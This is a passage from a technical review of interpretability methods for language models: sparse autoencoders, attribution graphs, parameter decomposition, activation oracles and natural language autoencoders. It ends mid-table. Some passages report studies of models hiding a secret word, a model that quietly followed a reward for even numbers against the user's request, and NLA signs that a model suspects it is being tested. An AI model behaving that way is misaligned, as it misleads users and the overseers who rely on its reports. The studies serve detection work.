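A perfectly repeatable dictionary could still be incomplete. The TopK SAEs for GPT-2 left about 11% of the variance unexplained, and allowing 80 active features instead of 64 reduced this only to about 10%. Variance is a poor measure of what a network uses, so the missing part could be more or less important than its share of the variance.

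The error also complicates interventions. If researchers change a feature and then replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, they change the feature and delete everything the SAE missed. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error:

new activation = h + W_dec(z′ − z)

Here z′ contains the edited strengths. This isolates the effect of the edit, but the part that the SAE missed still has no label.

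### Labels for an untrained network

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and obtained plausible automatic descriptions of the features. In several settings, the descriptions' average scores were similar to those for trained transformers. This resembles the problem with probes that learn a task themselves. Even a random network produces different activations for different words, so a feature can respond consistently to a word or group of words that the network never learned anything about.

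Repeatability distinguishes trained from untrained networks better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2, the share of stable features (those that reappear across seeds) fell sharply, although the descriptions could still score highly. So a good label is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned, and the evidence is stronger if the feature is also stable.

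### Concepts that form circles and surfaces

Representing a concept may take more than one direction. In activations from Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found the circle of weekdays that earlier studies had described and a bowl-shaped surface for colours, with hue changing around the bowl. Such curved shapes are called manifolds. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's answers also changed smoothly. Their prompts were designed to vary one concept at a time, so the shapes may be less clean in ordinary text.

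An SAE can describe a circle in many ways. Three vectors 120 degrees apart can reach every point in the plane using positive strengths, with at most two active at once. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, rotating all three vectors by the same angle works equally well, so training runs with different random seeds can produce different vectors. A larger dictionary could instead have one vector for each day. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling, because each feature covers one region of the shape.

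All five types of SAE they trained on Llama fell between these two solutions. The SAEs used more features than the shapes required, and the features' regions overlapped. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active for every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who looked at a "last digit is 7" feature would not learn that the model places years along a curve.

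To find which features belong together, Bhalla and colleagues recorded whether each feature was on (1) or off (−1) for many activations. They then fitted the Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

Here s_i is the state of feature i and h_i reflects how often it is on. J_ij is positive if features i and j tend to be on together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Features that tile a shape often exclude each other; for example, a text about Monday is usually not about Thursday. Strong values of either sign can therefore reveal a group. The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for degrees of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Comparing the directions of the dictionary vectors did not reveal the groups.

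This offers a more favourable explanation of unstable features. Two SAEs can divide the same circle differently and both be right. A global mapping could avoid the ambiguity by returning a position on the circle instead of a list of active features, but it would need a reliable way to find the circles. Bhalla and colleagues consider their own method a workaround because many features belong to more than one group.

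### Features of the activations or of the model?

An SAE's loss depends only on the activations, so its features may describe patterns in them that the network does not use. The coloured shapes show why this matters. Consider two networks with the same four-number activations:

- The first computes red minus blue for one output and circle minus square for another. It uses colour and shape separately.
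- The second has a neuron for each combination. For red circles, the neuron computes ReLU(red + circle − 1), which is 1 for red circles and 0 for the other three items.

The first network uses colours and shapes as its units of computation, while the second also has a unit for each combination. An SAE trained only on the activations they share gets identical data from both, so it must produce the same result. Neither unlimited data nor perfect agreement between seeds would distinguish the networks.

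Interventions add information, but they may not settle the question. Strengthening the "red circle" vector in the first network moves the colour output towards red and the shape output towards circle. The edit works as the label predicts, although the network never computes the combination. Likewise, the Golden Gate Bridge experiment shows that later layers respond to the feature's direction, but it does not establish that the bridge is one of the model's own units. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw a similar distinction between showing that an edit has an effect and explaining the network's normal computation.

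SAE features can still be useful despite this argument, since the masking experiments on GPT-2 show that stable features carry information the model uses to make predictions. But to learn how the network divides up that information, researchers also have to examine the later weights or use methods such as transcoders, which approximate what a layer computes.

### Making SAEs repeatable

Nelson and colleagues have a more modest goal: they want independent runs to agree. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if, given unlimited data, separate runs yield almost the same dictionary and almost the same feature strengths for each activation, apart from changes of order and sign. The strengths need a separate guarantee because, as they prove, for some dictionaries two encoders using exactly the same dictionary can reconstruct the activations equally well while activating different features.

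Their main theorem guarantees near-identifiability if four assumptions hold:

- The reconstruction error is low for practically every activation.
- Features that are active for the same input, or for any two observed inputs, are nearly perpendicular.
- Features occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.
- The strengths vary enough within each combination.

The second assumption is much easier to meet than the classic version, which covers every combination of features, including those that never occur. Researchers can also estimate from data how well a trained SAE meets it.

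They then changed the standard TopK SAE by allowing negative strengths, adding a penalty for overlap between features, and giving the encoder several steps to choose the active features. These changes worked very well on artificial data with a known dictionary. In the simpler test, the features that two runs both activated for the same input rose from 11% to 99.7% of those that either run activated.

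On a real language model, Pythia-160M, the results were mixed:

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 40% |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 63% |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.179 | 53% |
| With the multi-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 38% |

An overlap of 63% means two runs share about 31 of the 40 active features, compared with 23 for the standard SAE. But the version that was almost perfect on artificial data did worst here, despite its having the lowest error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training failed to find the best solution. Real activations may also violate the theorem's assumptions, including the assumption that error is low on practically every input.

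Repeatability is a minimum requirement, but it doesn't show that the features found are the ones the network uses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that allows only one active feature per input could find combinations of colour and shape in every run, even for a network that uses colour and shape separately.

### Atoms smaller than human concepts

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, start from a definition of the right units. A set of vectors counts as atoms if every activation is a sum of at most K of them and they overlap only slightly. The sum is then unique if the largest overlap μ between any two atoms satisfies

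μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

In the earlier example with "dog", "car" and "tree" at 120 degrees to one another, the overlap is 0.5, so uniqueness is guaranteed only for one concept at a time. With K = 50, the guarantee requires that no two atoms overlap by more than about 0.01. Hu and colleagues measure overlap with an inner product derived from the dictionary, because ordinary angles depend on the choice of coordinates.

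They also prove that an SAE can reconstruct the activations perfectly if its thresholds are high enough to ignore interference from other atoms but low enough to detect the atoms that are present. However, the proof sets the SAE's weights to the true atoms, so it shows only that a perfect solution exists if the true atoms exist. It doesn't show that training will find that solution or that no other dictionary would work as well.

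In practice, their SAE explained 95–97% of the variance in language models and scored above 98% on stability, their measure of how well the atoms can be distinguished from one another. They did not test whether the same atoms reappear with different seeds. The score also ignores the most extreme overlaps, so it is weaker than the condition in the theorem. Still, more stable dictionaries tended to have features with clearer meanings, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of model, dataset and SAE.

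Hu and colleagues compared the atoms with HowNet, a database in which experts describe words using small units of meaning called sememes. Only about 1% of the sememes matched a single atom. Most needed more than six, often from different layers. Groups of atoms matched the sememes much better, although some improvement was inevitable because a search chose the groups with the best scores. If this is right, the "correct" dictionary might exist without being a list of human concepts. A global mapping would then need a second step to assemble concepts from the atoms.

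### Parts with roles

Even a correct list of parts may leave out how they fit together. In the example with colours and shapes, a red circle beside a blue square and a blue circle beside a red square both give the sum (1, 1, 1, 1). Similarly, if an activation were just the sum of the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it would be the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

McCoy and colleagues propose that networks pair each element, called a filler, with a role such as subject or object. Their formula is

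activation ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The product f ⊗ r is a table containing every number in the filler's vector multiplied by every number in the role's vector. Let "cats" be (1, 0), "dogs" be (0, 1), the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). With cats as the subject and dogs as the object, the tables add up to [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. Swapping the animals gives [[0, 1], [1, 0]], so the two sentences now have different tables. The matrix W and offset b then turn the table into an activation.

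The formula needs far fewer vectors than a dictionary of combinations. One experiment used lists of nouns with 300 possible words and 12 possible positions. The formula uses 312 vectors for these, while a dictionary with a separate vector for each word in each position would need 3,600.

To test the formula, they fitted it to a network's activations, replaced the activations with its output and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answer. In small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, it did so at least 99.98% of the time when each role gave a letter's position from both ends. The formula worked badly when every letter had the same role. It also worked badly when roles were defined by the neighbouring letters, even though that scheme has 729 roles and the position scheme has only 21, so the success was not simply due to having more numbers to adjust.

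The formula also worked in GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. Editing a role changed the model's behaviour as expected. For example, moving "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" made the model behave as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula could also handle words in roles they had not had during fitting, which a lookup table could not do.

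These are the most encouraging results for a rule that works across many inputs, but they do not come from unsupervised discovery. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks with clear structure and supplied the fillers and roles themselves. More than one choice of roles can work. In the list-reversing networks, counting positions only from the end worked almost as well as counting from both ends. A scheme that counts from both ends can always reproduce one that counts from a single end, so a perfect fit does not show which scheme the network uses.

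## What do explanations of a single prompt or task establish?

Even a correct list of features doesn't explain how a network gets from an input to an output. To find out, researchers often pick one task and look for a circuit. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as the smallest part of a model's computation that carries out a given task. Other methods explain a single answer to a single prompt. Such explanations are much easier to obtain than a global mapping, and some researchers hope to combine them into a global account.

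### How to build an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, presents a widely used method for explaining a model's output on a single prompt. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which the model arrives at its next token.

The steps consist of features from a transcoder. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so its features approximate a computation. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They build the graph as follows:

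1. Replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder. For an 18-layer research model, this replacement chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.
2. Run the original model on one prompt and freeze its attention patterns (how much each token takes from each earlier token) and the factors by which normalisation divides each vector.
3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output. The result is a local replacement model, whose output on this prompt matches the original exactly.
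4. Trace the effects between features. Because of the freezing, each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.
5. Prune the graph to the parts that most influence the answer. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.
6. Group features with similar roles by hand.
7. Strengthen or suppress a group in the original model, and check whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts.

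An attribution graph takes its attention patterns, normalisation factors and error terms from one prompt, and its pruning and grouping depend on what mattered on that prompt. Only the transcoder is the same for every prompt. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and a fixed weight of 3 to a feature at another token. If attention passes on half of the signal, the contribution is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. On another prompt, the activation might be the same but attention might pass on only a tenth, making the contribution 0.6. Each graph would be correct for its own prompt, but neither would explain why attention differed.

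Error terms would produce the exact match in step 3 for any transcoder, however bad, so the match is no evidence that the local replacement model works like the original. That evidence has to come from the interventions.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that promote saying the name of a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the Austin features, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

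When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features instead led to answers that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

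The changes in the model's answers are the best evidence here. The procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the agreement between features in earlier layers. The researchers chose their groups before they saw the results of the interventions, so they are less likely to have fitted the groups to those results.

The two steps don't seem unique to Claude. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping and labelling of features, cites very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B. But the label "Texas" is partly specific to this prompt. One feature in that group responds to Texas law and government, a detail that doesn't matter here but could matter for a question about the state's courts.

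### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They say that even in those cases, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to the prompt's tokens and the rest to error terms, which have no interpretation. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing features from the real model. The estimates can therefore suggest experiments but not replace them. Predictions also became much worse many layers after an intervention.

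Some graphs leave out the step that most needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active just after the letter of the correct option. It didn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method had frozen. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. In another case, the model refused a malware request that contained scrambled words, and almost all the nodes on those words were error terms.

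### Weights that hold for every prompt

A transcoder also provides prompt-independent weights between features. If one feature writes to the residual stream and a later one reads from it, their global weight is the dot product of the first feature's write vector and the second's read vector. Together, these weights might seem to provide the global account that single graphs lack.

Interference between overlapping features makes the weights hard to interpret, because it gives almost every pair of features some weight. Many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so they never affect the model's behaviour. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

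They corrected for this by using data on which features are active together:

corrected weight = global weight × average(a_s × a_t) / average(a_t)

Here a_s is the activation of the feature that writes and a_t is the activation of the feature that reads. Suppose a "chess" feature has a weight of 4 to "tax law" and 1 to "say bishop". If "chess" and "tax law" are never active together, the corrected weight between them is 0. If the average activation of "chess", weighted by the activation of "say bishop", is 2, the corrected weight between those two features is 1 × 2 = 2.

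After this correction, more of the game feature's connections made sense. But the correction can also delete real connections. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer. If the suppression always worked, the two kinds of feature would never be active together, and their corrected weight would be 0. The correction also makes some tiny weights look important because the features they connect are often active together.

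Global weights were much easier to interpret in a narrow domain such as addition. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the sum along one path, while another path uses a "6 + 9" feature to determine that the answer ends in 5. The paths then combine to give 95. This method is quite different from carrying a one. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the last place would have given 92.

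They then took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of the sums. Most of the global weights among these features were interpretable. For instance, features for saying a number that ends in 5 received input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". This result goes well beyond a single prompt but is still far from covering everything the model does.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

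Parameter decomposition starts from the network's weights. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v and multiplies u by the result. If v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2), the activation (3, 1) gives a dot product of 3 and an output of (0, 6). The activation (0, 5) gives a dot product of 0, so deleting the piece would change nothing for that activation. Unlike an SAE, such a method has the information to distinguish networks that compute different things from the same activations.

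*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced earlier versions of this method. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to decompose a whole language model this way, apart from its embedding and unembedding. Their version, called VPD, trains a second network to predict which pieces are necessary at each token. Training keeps the number of necessary pieces small and requires that weakening or deleting the others in any combination leaves the output almost unchanged. To enforce this, VPD searches for the combinations that change the output most.

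Every combination matters because a decomposition could otherwise fit the training data perfectly without reflecting how the model works. For example, it could be a lookup table that gives each training input its own piece, which reproduces the right output when all the other pieces are off. This fails VPD's test because leaving a few of the other pieces on would ruin the output.

The model had 67 million parameters and four layers. VPD found about 10,000 active pieces and needed an average of 205 per token. Many had clear roles, such as one that responded to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. In a separate test, VPD didn't split the pieces further when given more room. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available rose eightfold, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew with the size of the dictionary.

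The decomposition still loses a good deal. Keeping only the necessary pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The search for damaging combinations also succeeded when it ran long enough. The KL divergence from the original output rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40 after 320, so some supposedly unnecessary pieces can change the output drastically.

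As a practical test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited a single piece to make the model complete emoticons with "o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They had also picked the task because it seemed to involve few pieces.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to the much larger Qwen-3-8B. They point out that weights can be decomposed in more than one way, and they narrow the choice by tying each piece to the activation features it reads or writes. This helps only to the extent that those features are well determined, which is doubtful for SAE features that change between training runs.

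### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Even a perfect score on a standard test may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check almost every candidate. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two algorithms for this are:

- Check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1.
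- Check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

Both always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so a researcher who wants to know how the network computes XOR has to choose between them.

Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They first looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They found 85, with an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for them in the network. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

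The theorem that any algorithm fits any network relies on extremely flexible maps, but these matches needed only simple rules for reading neurons as 0 or 1. But the counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they share almost all their connections.

The problem was worse in larger networks, where the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Language models learn an enormous number of tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations than these toy networks do. Nobody has shown this, however, and the same search found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a network trained to distinguish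 handwritten zeros from ones.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network might accept several, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions. But a researcher who says the network checks whether both inputs are 1 is making a stronger claim and has to rule out the alternatives.

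### Does every network come apart?

All these methods assume that a network has separable parts. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, turned this assumption into a test for classifiers. They build one smaller network for each class by switching off neurons or channels in the original, and then combine the smaller networks' predictions. A classifier passes if it meets three conditions:

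- The combined predictions differ from the original's on at most 10% of borderline inputs, the fifth on which the original is least certain.
- For any two of the smaller networks, the units they share make up at most half of those that either uses.
- Each smaller network leaves out at least 30% of the original's units.

| Model and task | Disagreement on borderline inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
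| BERT, 14 categories of encyclopedia entries | 5% | Passes |
| BERT, 4 categories of news | 21% | Fails |
| ResNet and DeiT, photographs | Above the limit | Fail |

According to the abstract, language models largely keep their behaviour when decomposed, while image models often don't. But the language tasks produced one pass and one failure, so the results don't support such a general contrast.

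Failing the test also shows only that this method found no suitable division. The method switches whole neurons on and off, so it could miss parts that lie along directions other than individual neurons. The test checks for a separate part for each class, but a network can be modular in other ways. A network that used the same fur detector for cats and dogs might have too much overlap between classes to pass but still be easy to understand.

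The test does show a weakness in judging a decomposition by its outputs alone. A standard pruning method's outputs differed from the original's on only 1% of borderline inputs, but the parts it produced for different classes were 99% identical.

### What a local claim should state

"Claude works out the state before the capital" sounds like a fact about the model in general. The experiment supports something narrower:

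| What to state | In the Dallas example |
|---|---|
| Inputs covered | One prompt about Dallas, with a prompt about Oakland as the source of the California features |
| Location | The group of Texas features, the tokens where they are active and the layers where the researchers changed them |
| Intervention and result | Replacing Texas with California changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", with attention patterns held fixed |
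| What remains unexplained | The influence of the error terms, the attention patterns and how much the direct path from Dallas contributes |

Researchers who make a claim about a whole task should also report how they chose the prompts and how many of them fit the explanation. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes activates features for a rhyming word before it starts the line that will end in that word, but they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan ahead, so the general claim that Claude plans its rhymes would be too strong.

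The unexplained share matters because another mechanism could account for it. Given the results on XOR, a good claim also includes the alternative explanations that the researchers tested and rejected.

### Joining local accounts

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which describes a curve accurately near one point. The curve y = x² has a slope of 2 at x = 1 and a slope of 6 at x = 3. Neither value holds for the whole curve, nor does their average. The rule that the slope is 2x covers every point. To combine attribution graphs from different prompts, researchers would similarly need a rule for how the frozen parts, above all the attention patterns, change with the prompt.

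Researchers would also have to recognise the same step in different graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The graphs would therefore show different features doing what looks like the same job. A researcher can connect the graphs by grouping these features by hand as "say 'during'", but this assumes that they do the same job. And if several algorithms fit each prompt, two graphs could represent one mechanism in incompatible ways.

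Parameter decomposition has a clearer way to combine explanations. For example, one input might need pieces A and B, and another B and C. If the unnecessary pieces are harmless in any combination, a model with only A, B and C will give nearly the right output for both inputs. Adding more inputs could eventually account for the whole network. However, VPD's search found damaging combinations of unnecessary pieces, so this condition doesn't yet fully hold.

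Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much of this robustness is necessary. Requiring all of it could rule out good explanations, because even pieces that normally do nothing produce a little noise, and a search can find combinations in which the noise adds up. They suggest requiring robustness only to deletions that researchers would realistically make. A combined account would then be reliable for most purposes, with rare exceptions. It would also need to explain how the pieces interact, since their current graphs show how strongly one piece influences another but not how to compute the second from the first.

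## Can activations be translated into ordinary language?

Researchers can train a language model to describe any activation in words, instead of joining explanations of single prompts. This is the most direct attempt so far at a global mapping into human terms. The same model handles every input, researchers don't have to list the concepts in advance, and anyone can read the descriptions. But it is difficult to tell whether a description is right, because there is no correct translation to compare it with.

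### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model, the target. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the target. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as whether a film review is positive, and a placeholder token for each activation. Near the start of the oracle's own processing, they change its activation r at each placeholder to

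r + |r| × v / |v|

where v is the target's activation. This adds the direction of v, scaled to the length of r.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about instructions the target model had received, yes/no questions about a text, and requests to name the tokens just before or after the activation. The oracles then worked on activations unlike those in their training. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. One oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting activations.

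An oracle does not reliably indicate when it is wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word task, which were right on 17% to 65% of samples. When asked how confident it was, one oracle answered 100% both when it correctly named the word "blue" and when it named a wrong word. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the answers agreed gave a much better indication of whether the oracle was right. Accuracy also rose when the oracle scored each of the twenty possible words, but this requires a list of candidates, which nobody has for a whole network.

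Training can even teach an oracle to leave something out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a particular word, expecting the oracles to become specialists in that word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. Probes could still find the word in the specialist oracles' own activations, so the information had reached these oracles even when they did not name it. An oracle's failure to name a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

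### How a natural language autoencoder works

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and their users need to know what to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that requires neither. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The verbaliser writes a text about an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

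Both start as copies of the target. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation in place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one under study. Training works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and, for each one, summarises what a language model would have to consider to predict what comes next.
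2. The verbaliser learns to write each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This stage is the warm start.
3. The verbaliser then writes its own explanations of other activations, and the reconstructor turns each explanation into a vector ĥ.
4. Reinforcement learning makes explanations with a small error |h − ĥ|² more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to reduce its error on the same explanations.
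5. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the verbaliser's choice of words close to what it was after the warm start.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − average of |h − ĥ|² / average of |h − h̄|²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 70% of the variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually reached 30–40% after the warm start and 60–80% by the end of training. Each NLA covers one layer of one model, so describing a whole network would take many NLAs.

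### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

If an explanation is right, changing it should change the target's behaviour in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the explanation. They then passed the old and new texts through the reconstructor and took the difference Δ between the two vectors. Finally, they added this difference to the activation at the line break:

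h → h + α|h| × Δ / |Δ|

With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Adding a "mouse" vector might make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had planned its rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem because its edit contained no number that the model could copy. The system prompt included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of a single token and steered the model with the difference.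 The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

They took the result as evidence that the explanation captured a belief about rewards. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker reading, in which the added vector works like a new instruction that penalises even numbers. On this reading, the experiment shows that this part of the activation influences the answer, but not whether it is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

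The same uncertainty affects the use of NLAs to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found explanations that mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of these the model itself never mentioned a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to make such explanations less common. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of "artificial prompt" or "benchmark format" would change in the same way. The problem is similar to choosing between "dog" and "fur" as the label for a direction.

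NLAs have also helped researchers find things they weren't looking for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, and the NLA explanations mentioned that other language long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that NLAs can reveal information missing from a model's answers. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, when a book was written and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of four to eight activations than when it read the text itself.

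### Useful text that is mostly unsupported

NLA explanations contain many false details. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and that statements repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They advise reading explanations for their themes.

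In September 2026, Lek, Xia and colleagues measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*). A language model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims.

These figures overstate the number of false statements about the network. A claim that the model is planning to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the word had not yet appeared, even if the claim were true. But this does not explain many of the errors. In one example, the singer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell in the source, but "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" in the explanation.

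The explanations were still informative. A judge that saw only the explanation answered questions about the source, such as its topic or grammatical tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. It also picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The invented names suggest how an explanation can be wrong but informative. The reconstructor could still infer from them that the text had just given someone's real name, and that the name ended in something like "-zell".

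In two studies, better reconstruction did not make NLA explanations more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their NLAs for Claude stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues later trained their own NLAs and found that unsupported claims and badly written sentences increased.

One reason may be that reconstruction hardly depends on most of the details. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced specific claims in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with false alternatives, one at a time. The replacement made a clear difference to the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, since a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, reconstruction held up when Dingeto paraphrased the text and collapsed when he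 masked the content words, so it seems to rely on the gist.

An experiment by Zhang and Turner shows how little reconstruction does to correct a bad start. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes their results. They trained one NLA on ordinary summaries and another on deliberately implausible ones, both for Qwen2.5-7B:

| | Ordinary start | Implausible start |
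|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training on reconstruction made the first NLA's claims less plausible too. A language model judged the claims, and Qwen2.5-7B is a fairly small model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. But the similar reconstruction scores show that a high score doesn't guarantee plausible text.

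### Swapping "dog" and "cat"

In October 2026, Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand an explanation correctly. A version with two words shows why. Suppose the target's activation is (1, 0) when it reads about a dog and (0, 1) when it reads about a cat. Two NLAs handle them as follows:

| | Text for (1, 0) | Text for (0, 1) | Vector for "dog" | Vector for "cat" |
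|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NLA | "dog" | "cat" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
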